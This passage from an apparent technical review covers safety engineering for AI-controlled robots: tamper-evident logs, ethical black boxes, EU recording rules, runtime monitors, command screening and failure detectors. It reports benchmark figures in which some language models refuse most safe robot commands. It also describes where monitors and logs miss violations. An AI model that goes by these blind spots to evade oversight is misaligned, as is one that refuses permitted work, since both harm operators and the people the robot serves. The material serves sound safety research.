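2. After every 100 entries, the recorder builds a Merkle tree with root *M*ₜ and links it to the previous batch: *R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁). If someone deletes a whole batch, the link no longer fits.
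3. The recorder posts *R*ₜ to a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy so that no single party can change it. This step is called anchoring.
4. An investigator who receives an entry and its proof recalculates *R*ₜ and compares it with the value on the blockchain.

They measured each layer with 10,000 synthetic events:

| Type of log | Median time per event | Time within which 99% of events finished | Bytes per event |
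|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text log | 20.3 µs | 30.7 µs | 272 |
| Structured entries with a hash chain | 48.2 µs | 76.8 µs | 477 |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 |
| With anchoring | 47.6 µs | 30 ms | 512 |

The median time per event is negligible, but about one event in a hundred takes far longer because it completes a batch. A servo loop running 1,000 times a second would miss about 30 cycles whenever a batch completed if it waited for the recorder. A robot's recorder therefore has to prepare its anchors separately from motion control.

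The researchers also edited, deleted and reordered entries at ten positions in the log. The hash chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the changes to the last entry because no entry followed it. The Merkle trees exposed all of them. Only anchoring revealed a fork, in which the operator keeps two consistent histories and shows each party a different one.

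Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself, at the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed. A robot that logs ten events a second produces 864,000 a day, which would cost about $20 to anchor on the cheaper network. The operator could still rewrite the last ten seconds of the log. Batches of 1,000 would cut the cost to about $2 a day but lengthen the exposed period to 100 seconds. After an accident, these unanchored seconds are likely to matter most. An emergency stop could trigger an immediate anchor, but the researchers did not test that.

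Their experiments involved software agents, and the only real data were 38 events from a coding agent. The blockchain is unnecessary when the parties can agree in advance on someone to hold the roots, such as an insurer or a timestamping service. An anchor also doesn't preserve the log entries, so if the operator loses them, the root proves only that a log existed.

### Events that nobody logged

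Bindschaedler and colleagues do not aim to guarantee that the log is complete. If a command reaches the motors without passing through the recorder, the log has no entry for it, and the remaining hashes still match. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which Dai and colleagues injected 28 omissions and fabrications into a log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, whereas a separate log outside the software detected all 28.

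Zhao proves that an auditor who reads only the log cannot detect a trip left out of it, however good the cryptography is. In one possible history of a month, the robot made only authorised trips. In another, it also made an unauthorised trip and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, so the auditor must reach the same conclusion in both. "Every trip was authorised" would be wrong in the second history, and "some trip was not" would be wrong in the first. The auditor can therefore conclude only that the log does not show whether every trip was authorised.

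The auditor therefore has to check the log against a record that neither the agent nor its operator writes, and then check that record against the log. The first check reveals entries for actions that never happened, and the second reveals actions that nobody logged.

In Zhao's constructed example, a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's signed and hash-chained log contains three. The log passes every integrity check. The agent may have sent the fourth email by another route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao leaves the sender of the fourth email undecided until another record shows who sent it.

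A robot's movements pass through no mail gateway, but other devices might register them. The options below are illustrations, not tested designs.

| Independent record | What it could reveal | What could mislead the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Revolution counter in the motor drive | Distance travelled that the log does not explain | Slipping wheels, or staff who push the robot by hand |
| Power draw | Motor activity when the log shows none | Slow movements that barely register, or other equipment on the same supply |
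| Site camera | Which robot moved, when and where | Blind spots and poor light |

If the counter shows 412 metres for a shift and the logged trips add up to 395, the log is missing 17 metres. Wheel slip of 1% would explain about 4 of them, leaving the operator to account for the other 13. The counter is useful only if the operator cannot reset it. Zhao's proofs assume that the independent record is accurate and beyond the operator's control, which is difficult to achieve with a component inside the operator's robot.

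A claim such as "a person approved every trip in March" is easier to disprove than to confirm. A camera recording of a single trip that month disproves it if the record of approvals is complete and contains none for that trip. To confirm the claim, the auditor has to show that the camera would have captured every trip.

Zhao also wants the operator to specify four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the decision rule. The claim "our robot logs everything" specifies none of these. Zhao has not tested the method on a real deployment.

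### Flight recorders and the ethical black box

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) reports that aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958 and that modern ones record more than 1,000 parameters. A flight recorder typically keeps at least the last 25 hours of flight, and an armoured casing protects its memory from impact, fire and water. A car's event data recorder usually keeps only a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a collision.

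Winfield and colleagues propose a similar device for robots that interact with people. Their ethical black box receives data from the robot but sends nothing back, so it cannot disturb the robot's operation. Each record carries the date, the time and one or more kinds of data:

| Data | Suggested default interval |
|---|---|
| Actuator positions and short-range sensor readings | 2 seconds |
| Camera image | 10 seconds, or longer for a slow robot |
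| Commands from the user and the robot's replies | Whenever they occur |

The format also has a field for the robot's decision and the reason for it, such as "obstacle detected". When the storage is full, each new record overwrites the oldest one.

These intervals are too long for many accidents. A robot moving at one metre per second covers two metres between readings, and an arm that carries out 20 actions a second completes 40. Apart from the times, the record's size and a checksum, every field for operational data is optional, so a recorder could follow the draft and store almost nothing about the accident. The checksum uses a non-cryptographic hash function. It can reveal accidental damage, but anyone who edits a record can calculate a matching checksum.

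Overwriting complicates adding a hash chain. Once the first two trips in the warehouse log are overwritten, nobody can recalculate the chain from the beginning, so the recorder has to keep the fingerprint 655 as a new starting point, preferably with a copy held elsewhere.

The draft does not specify the hardware or how well it must withstand a crash. Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues built a prototype recorder for hospital transport robots, described in *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022). It uses a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, and stores the data on an SD card. Their design calls for a separate power supply, so that the recorder keeps working if the robot's supply fails. The robot copies its data to a central server when it returns to its charging station after a mission. Data from finished missions is therefore safe, but a crash that destroys the card also destroys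 the record of the mission in progress.

A recorder should also cover more than the agent's actions. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) cites a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents with industrial robots and manipulators. Only about 20% of them happened during undisturbed automatic operation, and many were linked to troubleshooting. If the same holds for robots with AI planners, investigators will need to know when someone opened a guard, switched to manual control or restarted the machine.

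The same paper describes a possible conflict between using the data to learn from accidents and using it to establish who was responsible, which chain-of-custody records help to do. Accident investigators ask what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. They usually keep this work apart from any search for blame so that witnesses speak openly. An operator who expects the black box to serve as evidence in a lawsuit may install one that records as little as possible, which the many optional fields would allow.

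### Storage for camera images

Camera images can show things that log entries don't record, such as a person stepping out from behind a shelf, but they take up far more space. The estimate below assumes a robot that runs all day with four video cameras, each recording at 5 megabits per second. The log entry size comes from the Agent Flight Recorder, and the image size comes from an example by Winfield and colleagues.

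| Data | Per day | Six months | Time to fill one terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten log entries a second, 512 bytes each | 0.44 GB | 81 GB | About 6 years |
| One image every ten seconds, 307,200 bytes each | 2.7 GB | 486 GB | About 1 year |
| Four video streams | 216 GB | 39.5 TB | 4.6 days |

A fleet of 50 robots would produce almost two petabytes of video in six months, so operators have a strong reason to overwrite video after a few days and keep the log entries much longer.

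One compromise is to save the video from 30 seconds before an incident to 30 seconds after it, which takes only about 150 megabytes for all four cameras. However, something has to trigger the saving, and if the robot does not detect that it has hit someone, it will overwrite the recording as usual. The log can also hold a hash of each video segment, which makes it possible to detect an edited copy but not to recover a segment that the robot has overwritten.

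### Aligning the clocks

An investigator often has to combine records from devices whose clocks disagree, so the ethical black box stores both its own time and the robot's time in each operational record. Mitrevski and colleagues use the timestamp that comes with each message and add a local one only if the message has none.

A clock error can reverse the apparent order of two events. Suppose a robot's log shows a braking command at 14:00:03.30, and a site camera shows a worker stepping into the aisle at 14:00:03.00, so the robot appears to have reacted to the worker after 0.30 seconds. The robot also flashed a light in front of the camera at the start and end of the day. Comparing the times that the robot and the camera recorded for each flash shows that the robot's clock was 0.40 seconds ahead of the camera's at 08:00 and 0.52 seconds ahead at 20:00. If the clock drifted steadily, it was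 0.46 seconds ahead at 14:00. The robot therefore braked at 14:00:02.84 by the camera's clock, 0.16 seconds before the worker stepped out, so something else must have caused it to brake.

A hash chain preserves the order in which the recorder wrote the entries, but not the time of each event. In Winfield and colleagues' example log, a "Run" command is timestamped almost 11 seconds earlier than the record before it. This is probably a copying error, but in a real log an investigator could not tell whether someone had reset the clock. The Agent Flight Recorder therefore also numbers its entries in sequence and marks those that belong to simultaneous actions. Anchoring shows that an entry existed by the time its root appeared on the blockchain, but the entry could still describe an event from hours earlier.

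### Privacy and deletion

A hospital robot's recorder may contain images of patients, who may have a legal right to have their data deleted. Deleting an entry would break the hash chain. Kodathala and Bindschaedler et al. both encrypt the sensitive content and keep the chain intact when that content must be removed. In the Agent Flight Recorder, the chain covers only basic facts about the event and a hash of the content. If the operator destroys the decryption key, nobody can read the content, but the chain remains valid.

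The Agent Flight Recorder derives each event's key from a single key for the whole batch, so an auditor investigating three events can receive those three keys and read nothing else. Deleting one event's key achieves nothing while the batch key exists, because anyone who holds the batch key can derive the deleted key again. The operator must instead destroy the batch key or change how it is protected.

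Some information remains even then. The times and tool names may reveal that a robot visited a particular patient's room every night. If the deleted content was short and predictable, such as "dose refused", someone could also hash likely phrases until one matched. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys satisfies European data protection law. They say compliance depends on the jurisdiction, the remaining data and the retention policy.

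An operator could also use deletion to hide evidence. For example, they could destroy the key to the only record that shows a collision and cite the patient's privacy. The chain would prove that an event took place at that time, but not what it was.

### Recording duties under the EU's AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Zhang notes that Article 19 requires the logs to be kept for at least six months. The Act does not require hash chains or any other cryptographic protection, or specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent.

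Zhang gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but the EU has since postponed these duties. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The logging duty now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I.

The Omnibus also moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. Most of the Act's requirements, including Article 12, do not apply directly to products in Section B. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, reports that the European Commission is to add the technical duties for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a type of supplementary law. Until then, the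 regulation's existing safety requirements still apply in full.

A robot's planner may fall outside the high-risk category. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, explains that AI performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI intended solely for automation or convenience does not qualify, even inside a regulated product. A planner that chooses which pallet to fetch would probably not be a safety component, but an AI system that detects people and stops the robot probably would be.

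### Machinery and automated driving

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers machines such as warehouse robots and excavators. It excludes most road vehicles, aircraft, military machines, machines designed for temporary research in laboratories, and household appliances covered by separate electrical rules. It replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027 (van der Zwaan, 2026).

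Annex III of the regulation sets three record-keeping duties. A machine must collect evidence of interventions in its safety-relevant software, whether legitimate or not. It must keep a tracing log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after the machine is on the market or in service, and retain that log for five years after each upload. If a machine's control system can change its own behaviour and has some autonomy, the machine must also record data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems and keep that data for one year. A draft European standard, prEN 50742, covers the protection of machines against corruption and includes tracing logs, according to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026).

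The tracing log and the decision data serve only to show a national authority, on reasoned request, that the machine complies with the regulation. After an accident, the tracing log could show that someone replaced a speed limiter's software the day before, but not who sent the robot down the aisle or what the planner had proposed. An operator who wants a full chain of custody therefore has to record more than the regulation requires.

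The United Nations' vehicle-regulation forum adopted UN Regulation No. 157 for automated lane-keeping systems in road vehicles in 2020. The regulation requires a data storage system for automated driving, which records the date and time whenever the lane-keeping system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre. The data must remain readable after an impact as severe as those in standard UN crash tests. Investigators can use the data to establish whether the driver or the system was in control, but not what the system's cameras detected or why it failed to brake.

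## Monitored conditions that trigger intervention

Logs and recorders help people understand an accident afterwards, but preventing one requires something outside the planner to detect the danger while the machine can still slow down or stop. A monitor compares a measured or estimated quantity with a condition, often many times a second, and raises a trigger when the condition fails. The designer chooses the quantity, the limit, the time between checks and how long the condition may fail before the monitor raises a trigger. A stricter limit catches more dangers but also causes more unnecessary stops.

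### Measurements, estimates and judgements

Conditions differ in how much the monitor has to infer.

| What the condition needs | Examples | What can mislead the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | Motor speed, gripper force, a joint at its limit, a lost heartbeat | A broken or badly calibrated sensor |
| Estimate | Distance to a person, position inside a permitted zone | A blocked view, an outdated map |
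| Judgement about the planner | Unfamiliar camera images, inconsistent actions, predicted task failure | A planner that is consistently wrong, or a harmless situation that looks unusual |

A heartbeat is a message that a component sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. If a motor controller is due to receive one every 50 milliseconds and gets none for 150, it can trigger a stop without diagnosing the fault. A withdrawn permission, like the closed dumping site in the excavator tests, can act as a trigger in the same way.

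Estimates need an allowance for error. Or describes a conservative rule in which an action has to satisfy every constraint in every state that the evidence leaves possible. If *U* is the set of possible states and each constraint *c*ₖ is satisfied when its value is zero or less, the worst case is

*q*(*a*) = max over *s* in *U*, and over all *k*, of *c*ₖ(*a*, *s*),

and the action *a* may proceed only if *q*(*a*) ≤ 0.

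Suppose a robot must stay at least 1.8 metres from people, and its scanner places the nearest person at 2.0 metres, with an error of up to 0.3 metres. The person could be only 1.7 metres away, so the monitor triggers an intervention. If dust on the scanner increases the possible error, the monitor triggers at a greater estimated distance, so it can intervene even if nobody has moved. The monitor protects people only if their true position is within the assumed margin of error, so an allowance of 0.3 metres is too small if the scanner is off by half a metre.

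### Stopping distance

The most familiar condition of this kind is whether a moving machine still has room to stop. For the warehouse robot on its way to the pallet, Or calculates the distance it needs as

*d* = *v*τ + *v*²/(2*b*) + *m*,

where *v* is the speed, τ the delay before braking starts, *b* the braking deceleration and *m* a safety margin. At 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking of 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, the three terms are 0.30, 0.45 and 0.20 metres. The robot needs 0.95 metres.

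The monitor compares the clearance the robot needs with the reliable clearance, which is the estimated clearance minus its possible error. If a pallet hides part of the aisle and reduces the reliable clearance to 0.8 metres, the monitor must trigger, however confident the planner is. A full stop may not be necessary, because slowing to 1.0 metre per second would reduce the clearance needed to 0.76 metres. At 2.4 metres per second the robot would need 2.6 metres, because doubling the speed quadruples the braking term.

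The delay τ has to include the time between checks, as it does for the excavator's supervisor. At ten checks a second, this time can add 12 centimetres to the limit, so the limit should be 1.07 metres if the 0.25 seconds in the example left it out.

Or's formula also assumes that the obstacle stays still. For people who share a workspace with a robot arm, safety engineers use speed-and-separation monitoring, in which the required distance depends on how both the person and the robot move. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots published in 2016, defines this distance as the sum of how far the person moves while the robot reacts and brakes, how far the robot moves in that time, how far a body part can reach into the area before the sensor detects it, and the uncertainty in both positions. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots,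 incorporated material from this specification.

The person's movement can be the largest of these distances. The warehouse robot takes 0.25 seconds to react and 0.75 seconds to brake, and someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.6 metres in that time. The robot would have to start stopping when the person is 2.55 metres away, even without an allowance for reaching arms. A monitor designed for shelves and pallets would not stop the robot until 0.95 metres, which is much too late for a person walking towards it.

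### Conditions compiled from a task

A stopping-distance rule applies to every journey, but a robot carrying hot coffee also needs conditions that would make no sense for a robot carrying towels. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, present SafeGate, which derives such conditions from the command. It works in six stages:

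1. A language model looks for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards. It considers first the command alone, then the surroundings, then what the system knows about the person the robot is serving. It also lists important information that is missing.
2. The software matches each hazard with a template that people have written and fills in the objects from the command.
3. Fixed rules decide what happens to the command. They reject it if it involves a severe hazard that nothing can prevent. They defer it, which means asking a person, if critical information is missing, a critical hazard is uncertain or no template fits. Otherwise they authorise it.
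4. For an authorised command, the software combines the conditions from the matching templates into a contract.
5. A checker works through the plan symbolically, action by action, and tests each expected state against the contract. If repeated repairs of the plan fail, it rejects the command.
6. A monitor checks the contract while the robot carries out the plan.

The contract has three parts, *C* = (*I*, *G*, *A*): invariants, guards and abort conditions. One of the paper's example commands is "bring the hot coffee to my daughter". The gate would probably defer it at first, because the daughter could be three years old or thirty. If she turns out to be an adult, the contract might look like this (the conditions are illustrative and do not come from the paper):

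| Part | Rule | Condition for the coffee | When the monitor checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Must hold in every state | The cup has a lid | After each action |
| Guard | Must hold before a particular action | The daughter is seated before the robot hands over the cup | Before that action |
| Abort condition | Must never become true | A child is within half a metre of the cup | Before and after each action |

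An abort condition is the negation of an invariant. For example, the abort condition "a child is near" corresponds to the invariant "no child is near". In practice they differ because the monitor also checks abort conditions just before the robot acts. Any violation halts the robot, and the monitor then rejects every later action, so the planner cannot override the halt.

Checks before and after each action miss what happens during it. If "carry the cup to the living room" takes 20 seconds, a child could run up to the robot and away again between two checks. The contract therefore cannot replace a faster monitor for distance and speed. It also covers only hazards that the language model identified in the first stage. If the model misses the heat of the coffee, no template adds a condition about it for the fixed rules to enforce.

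Obi and colleagues tested the first three stages on 230 written commands, including 83 safe and 100 unsafe ones. The others were ambiguous.

| Method | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o with a safety prompt | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a safety prompt | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
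| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot defer |

SafeGate made few unnecessary refusals and no unsafe approvals, although zero unsafe approvals in 100 is still consistent with a true rate of about 3%. The comparison with SELP is somewhat unfair because SELP checks plans and assumes that the command itself is safe. SafeGate did worst on the ambiguous commands, where it should have asked for clarification but did so in fewer than a third of the cases.

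In 30 simulated household scenarios, SafeGate blocked every command, while RoboGuard authorised 28. All 30 were hazardous, so a system that refused everything would have matched SafeGate's result. Because SafeGate let none of the commands run, the scenarios did not test its monitor. Obi and colleagues used the contracts and the monitor on a real robot and call them useful, but they describe the outcome only in words. The evidence for SafeGate is therefore mostly about screening commands, with little on how well it detects trouble once the robot is moving.

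### Screening before motion and detection during it

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* measured both in one simulation of an industrial arm on a mobile base. It tested each method in 1,000 randomised trials. Half included an unauthorised request, such as an action in a forbidden zone. In the other half, the robot started with a permitted action and the researchers then introduced a violation, such as a person entering the workspace.

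The governance layer intercepted 96.2% of the unauthorised requests but detected only 61.3% of the violations during execution. Two comparison systems that only screened requests, modelled on the published designs AutoRT and RoboGuard, intercepted the same 96.2% but detected none of the violations during execution. The missed requests mostly depended on context, such as when the planner called a registered skill in an environment where the rules did not allow it.

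Monitoring during motion is harder than screening, in which the gate compares written values with written rules while the robot stands still. The monitor has to infer from sensor signals that something has changed, and do so before the robot travels much further.

However, this simulation cannot show how large the difference is on a real robot, because the researchers set the monitor's ability to detect violations themselves. They gave it a detection probability of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the environment. The average is 0.6, so a result of 61.3% is close to what they put in. The rates for individual violations also reflect settings:

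| Violation during execution | Detected |
|---|---|
| The action did not have its intended result | 75.8% |
| Speed limit exceeded | 73.5% |
| Too many retries | 69.7% |
| Force limit exceeded | 68.8% |
| Forbidden zone entered | 50.3% |
| Person too close | 24.8% |

The conditions that need an estimate have the lowest rates, as one might expect on a real machine, but here the program caused the low rate for people. It ignored a nearby person unless the detection probability was above 0.7, which was true only in the environment meant for shared use with people. An operator who chose the wrong environment setting would therefore turn off the most important check, even if every sensor worked.

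The robot continued unsafely after every violation without monitoring, but after only 22.2% of violations with it. When the researchers set the detection probability to zero, the share was still 79.6%, so detection does not explain about 20 percentage points of the improvement. At a probability of one, the monitor detected 96.4% of violations and the robot never continued unsafely. The researchers argue that such a sensitive monitor would raise more false alarms, but they did not measure false alarms when they varied the detection probability.

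A monitor that misses a violation may detect it at the next check. If each check succeeds with probability *s*, the chance of detection within *k* checks is 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ. With *s* = 0.6, three checks give 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%. This assumes the checks fail independently, but a shelf that blocks the camera's view of a person will probably still block it a tenth of a second later.

### Failure detectors for VLA models

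A VLA model can fail while speed, force and distances are all within their limits, so it needs another kind of monitor. It may, for example, close the gripper beside a cup and carry on as if it were holding the cup. *SAFE* (2025) reports that such models succeed 80 to 90% of the time on tasks they were trained on and 30 to 60% of the time on new ones. Several groups have therefore built detectors that estimate from the model's behaviour whether the task is failing.

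The detector in *SAFE* reads the model's features, the internal numbers in its last layer before it produces an action. A small neural network turns these features into a failure score. The researchers trained the network on successful and failed runs and needed to label only each run's outcome, not when it went wrong. On a real Franka arm, they collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks and held three randomly chosen tasks out of training. The detector adds less than a millisecond to each step.

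*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that doesn't require failed runs, which are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect. The detector triggers if either of two scores is too high.

The first score measures how unfamiliar the situation is. From the training data, the researchers calculate the mean μ and the covariance Σ of the model's features, which describe their usual values and how they vary together. For new features *f*, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance

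(*f* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − μ),

which counts a deviation more heavily in directions where the features normally vary little. The detector calculates it separately for each future action in the chunk and uses the highest value.

The second score measures whether the model keeps to its own plan. Successive action chunks overlap when the robot switches to a new one before finishing the last. If one chunk predicts the hand 30 centimetres to the right and the next puts it at 22 for the same moment, the chunks disagree by 8 centimetres. The detector divides such differences by a measure of the robot's speed, since an 8-centimetre change matters more in a slow, precise movement. A healthy model also changes its plan occasionally, so the detector smooths the score over time:

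new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × current disagreement.

Smoothing reduces false alarms but delays real ones. If the disagreement jumps to a constant high value, the smoothed score takes seven updates to get halfway there. With a new chunk every half-second, that is 3.5 seconds, which is too long to prevent a collision. The unfamiliarity score needs no smoothing and usually reacts earlier, but it is less accurate.

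The disagreement score is good at detecting jerky movement, while the unfamiliarity score works better when the robot keeps repeating a failed attempt. Both may miss a model that confidently stops or consistently ignores its instruction. Seligmann and colleagues state that the detector offers no formal safety guarantee and that nobody should rely on it alone around people.

### How a threshold is calibrated

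A detector needs a threshold to determine which scores are too high. Most of these detectors set it with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses runs known to be successful. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes a simple version, which takes the highest score from each of these calibration runs and sets the threshold so that 90% of those maxima fall below it.

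Suppose the developers sort 19 successful runs by each run's highest score, from lowest to highest, and use the 18th score as the threshold. If the next successful run resembles the earlier ones, its highest score is equally likely to fall into any of the 20 positions around the 19 known scores. Two of those positions lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 20, or 10%. Guaranteeing a 1% chance would require at least 99 successful runs, because with fewer, a new successful run would exceed even the highest known score more than 1% of the time. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits the small-sample correction and so treats its error level as approximate.

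*SAFE* uses a threshold that changes during the run, μₜ + *h*ₜ, where μₜ is the mean score of successful runs at time *t* and *h*ₜ is an added band. One version of its score adds a value between 0 and 1 at every step, so it rises even in successful runs, and a long one would eventually set off the alarm if the threshold were constant. Seligmann and colleagues chose a constant threshold because some of their tasks, such as one with a drawer, vary greatly in length, so 20 seconds after the start, each run is at a different point in the task.

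Either way, the error level applies to a whole successful run, not to each check. At 10%, a robot that completes 200 tasks a day would raise about 20 false alarms a day. Developers choose quite different levels. *Foresight* (2026), which predicts failures in long tasks, reports results at levels from 2% to 20% in simulation and at 10% on a real arm.

The calculation also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. *SAFECAST* (2026) notes that VLA models remain sensitive to changes after deployment, such as differences between the test site and the real one. A new lamp above the workbench could raise the score of every run, including successful ones, and the 10% guarantee would no longer hold. *SAFE* calibrated on practised tasks and tested on unfamiliar ones, where the guarantee does not strictly apply.

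### Results on real robots

Seligmann and colleagues tested two VLA models on six tasks with a real robot, with about 80 runs for each. Their main results summarize the detector's performance across all possible thresholds in two numbers. The first is the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct and recall is the share of failures the detector finds. A value of 1 means some threshold finds every failure without a false alarm. The second is the detection time as a fraction of the run, with a missed failure counted as 1, so lower values are better.

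| Task | X-VLA: accuracy | X-VLA: detection time | π₀.₅: accuracy | π₀.₅: detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Drawer | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Cups | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Kitchen | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| Stack T | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| Mixer | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.27 |

The same detector worked much better with X-VLA than with π₀.₅ on four of the six tasks, so a developer who changes the model has to test the detector again. Part of the difference may come from how often each model fails. Random alarms would score an accuracy equal to the share of runs that fail, so every detector looks better on a model that fails often. The detector added 1 to 2% to the time needed to produce an action. The competing methods, which have the model generate 32 alternative actions each time, were too slow to run on the robot, and the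 researchers tested them on recordings.

Averages over all thresholds are useful for comparing detectors, but they don't show how many failures a monitor will find, or how many false alarms it will raise, at the one threshold an operator chooses. The main measure in *SAFE*, the probability that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one, has the same limitation. In simulation, the better version of SAFE averaged 78% on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 74% for the best alternative and 50% for guessing. It also ranked first on the real robot arm.

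The lead time is even less certain. A detection time of 0.49 means that very roughly half the run was over when the alarm came. Seligmann and colleagues measure the time saved compared with waiting for the end of the run, because their robots may retry a failed step, which makes it impossible to say exactly when the run failed. If a cup falls over a fifth of the way through and the alarm comes halfway, the measure still records a gain. *SAFE* shows two failed runs from the real arm in which one alarm came after the robot had frozen and the other after the object had slipped out of the gripper. In simulation, some of its alarms may have come before the point at which a person judged the run to have failed. *FailureSpot* (2026) likewise compares the alarm with the onset of the failure, which is a better test of whether anyone could have intervened. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based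 Generalist Robot Policies* points out that an early alarm is worth little on its own, since a detector that flags every run immediately would have a perfect detection time.

A detector can recognize that a task is failing without correctly identifying the type of failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested both abilities on a real robot, where guessing the type would be right 20% of the time. The detector identified the type correctly in 54 to 57% of cases on practised tasks, but in only 13 to 22% on unfamiliar ones. A system that chose its response based on the predicted type would therefore often choose wrongly on unfamiliar tasks.

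These detectors also predict task failure, which is different from danger. A robot can fail harmlessly by dropping a sponge, or endanger someone by brushing past their face while delivering a box on time. The detectors can alert an operator when a robot needs help, but protecting people still requires measuring speed, force and distance.

### The cost of false alarms

Even a very accurate monitor can stop a robot too often, because it makes so many checks. At ten checks a second, an eight-hour shift contains 10 × 3,600 × 8 = 288,000 checks. If one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm and the errors are independent, the robot stops needlessly about 29 times per shift, or once every 17 minutes. Reducing this to one false stop per shift would require a false alarm rate of one in 288,000 checks.

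Real dangers are much rarer than false alarms. If two occur in a shift and the monitor detects both, only 2 of its 31 alarms are genuine. Staff who have walked over to the robot 29 times for nothing may begin to restart it without looking, or ask someone to raise the limit. Each additional monitor adds its own false alarms, so five with the same error rate would stop the robot about 144 times a shift.

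In theory, requiring two failed checks in a row greatly reduces false stops. If errors are independent, the chance of two together is one in 100 million, which gives about one false stop in 350 shifts. Waiting for the second check delays the stop by a tenth of a second, so the stopping distance has to include an extra 12 centimetres at 1.2 metres per second.

Errors are seldom independent, though. If the scanner registers sunlight on a wet floor as an obstacle, it will probably do so for several seconds. The robot then stops once instead of dozens of times, so the total may be well below 29, but the second check fails for the same reason as the first and doesn't prevent the false stop. An operator therefore has to count false stops over many shifts at the actual site, including the hour when the sun comes through the loading door.

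## Safety filters, shields and backup controllers

Stopping a machine when a monitor raises a trigger interrupts the task, and in some situations a sudden stop adds to the danger. Engineers have several ways to limit the action instead and let the work continue. For example, a simpler controller can take over for a few seconds, or a filter can slow or redirect a movement by the smallest amount that keeps it safe. These methods work only if they act while the machine can still avoid harm.

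### The Simplex architecture

Engineers first proposed the Simplex architecture as a way to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. In this design, a high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the machine. A backup controller performs less well but behaves predictably, and a monitor decides which of the two drives the motors. The safety argument covers only the backup controller and the monitor's switching rule, so developers can replace the high-performance controller without proving anything about the new one.

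In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built such a system for a pole that swings freely on the end of a motor-driven arm. A neural network running under Linux balances the pole upright, while the monitor and the backup controller run under a separate real-time operating system on the same circuit board. A hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines, separates the two systems. The network has no direct access to the motor, and the monitor also checks that the network's commands arrive on time. The slowest round trip took 3.98 milliseconds of the 4-millisecond control cycle.

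The monitor needs a description of the situations the backup controller can handle. A controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it brings the system back to equilibrium, which here means the pole is upright. A pole that leans slightly is inside the region, but one that leans far and is falling fast is outside it because the motor can't move the arm quickly enough to catch it.

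Nobody can calculate the exact region for this pendulum with a formula, so Nesti and colleagues approximate it from the inside with an ellipsoid:

*x*ᵀ*Px* < 1

The state *x* consists of the two angles and their speeds, and the matrix *P* sets the ellipsoid's shape. The value of *x*ᵀ*Px* is 0 when the pole is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid, where the backup controller takes over.

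If the network regained control as soon as the value fell below 1, the two controllers might alternate many times a second. This rapid switching, called chattering, wears out motors and makes the motion jerky. The monitor therefore returns control to the network only when the value has fallen below 0.1. In a recorded test, someone pushed the pole, the network began to lose control of it, and the backup controller restored its balance before the network resumed.

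### Switching while recovery is still possible

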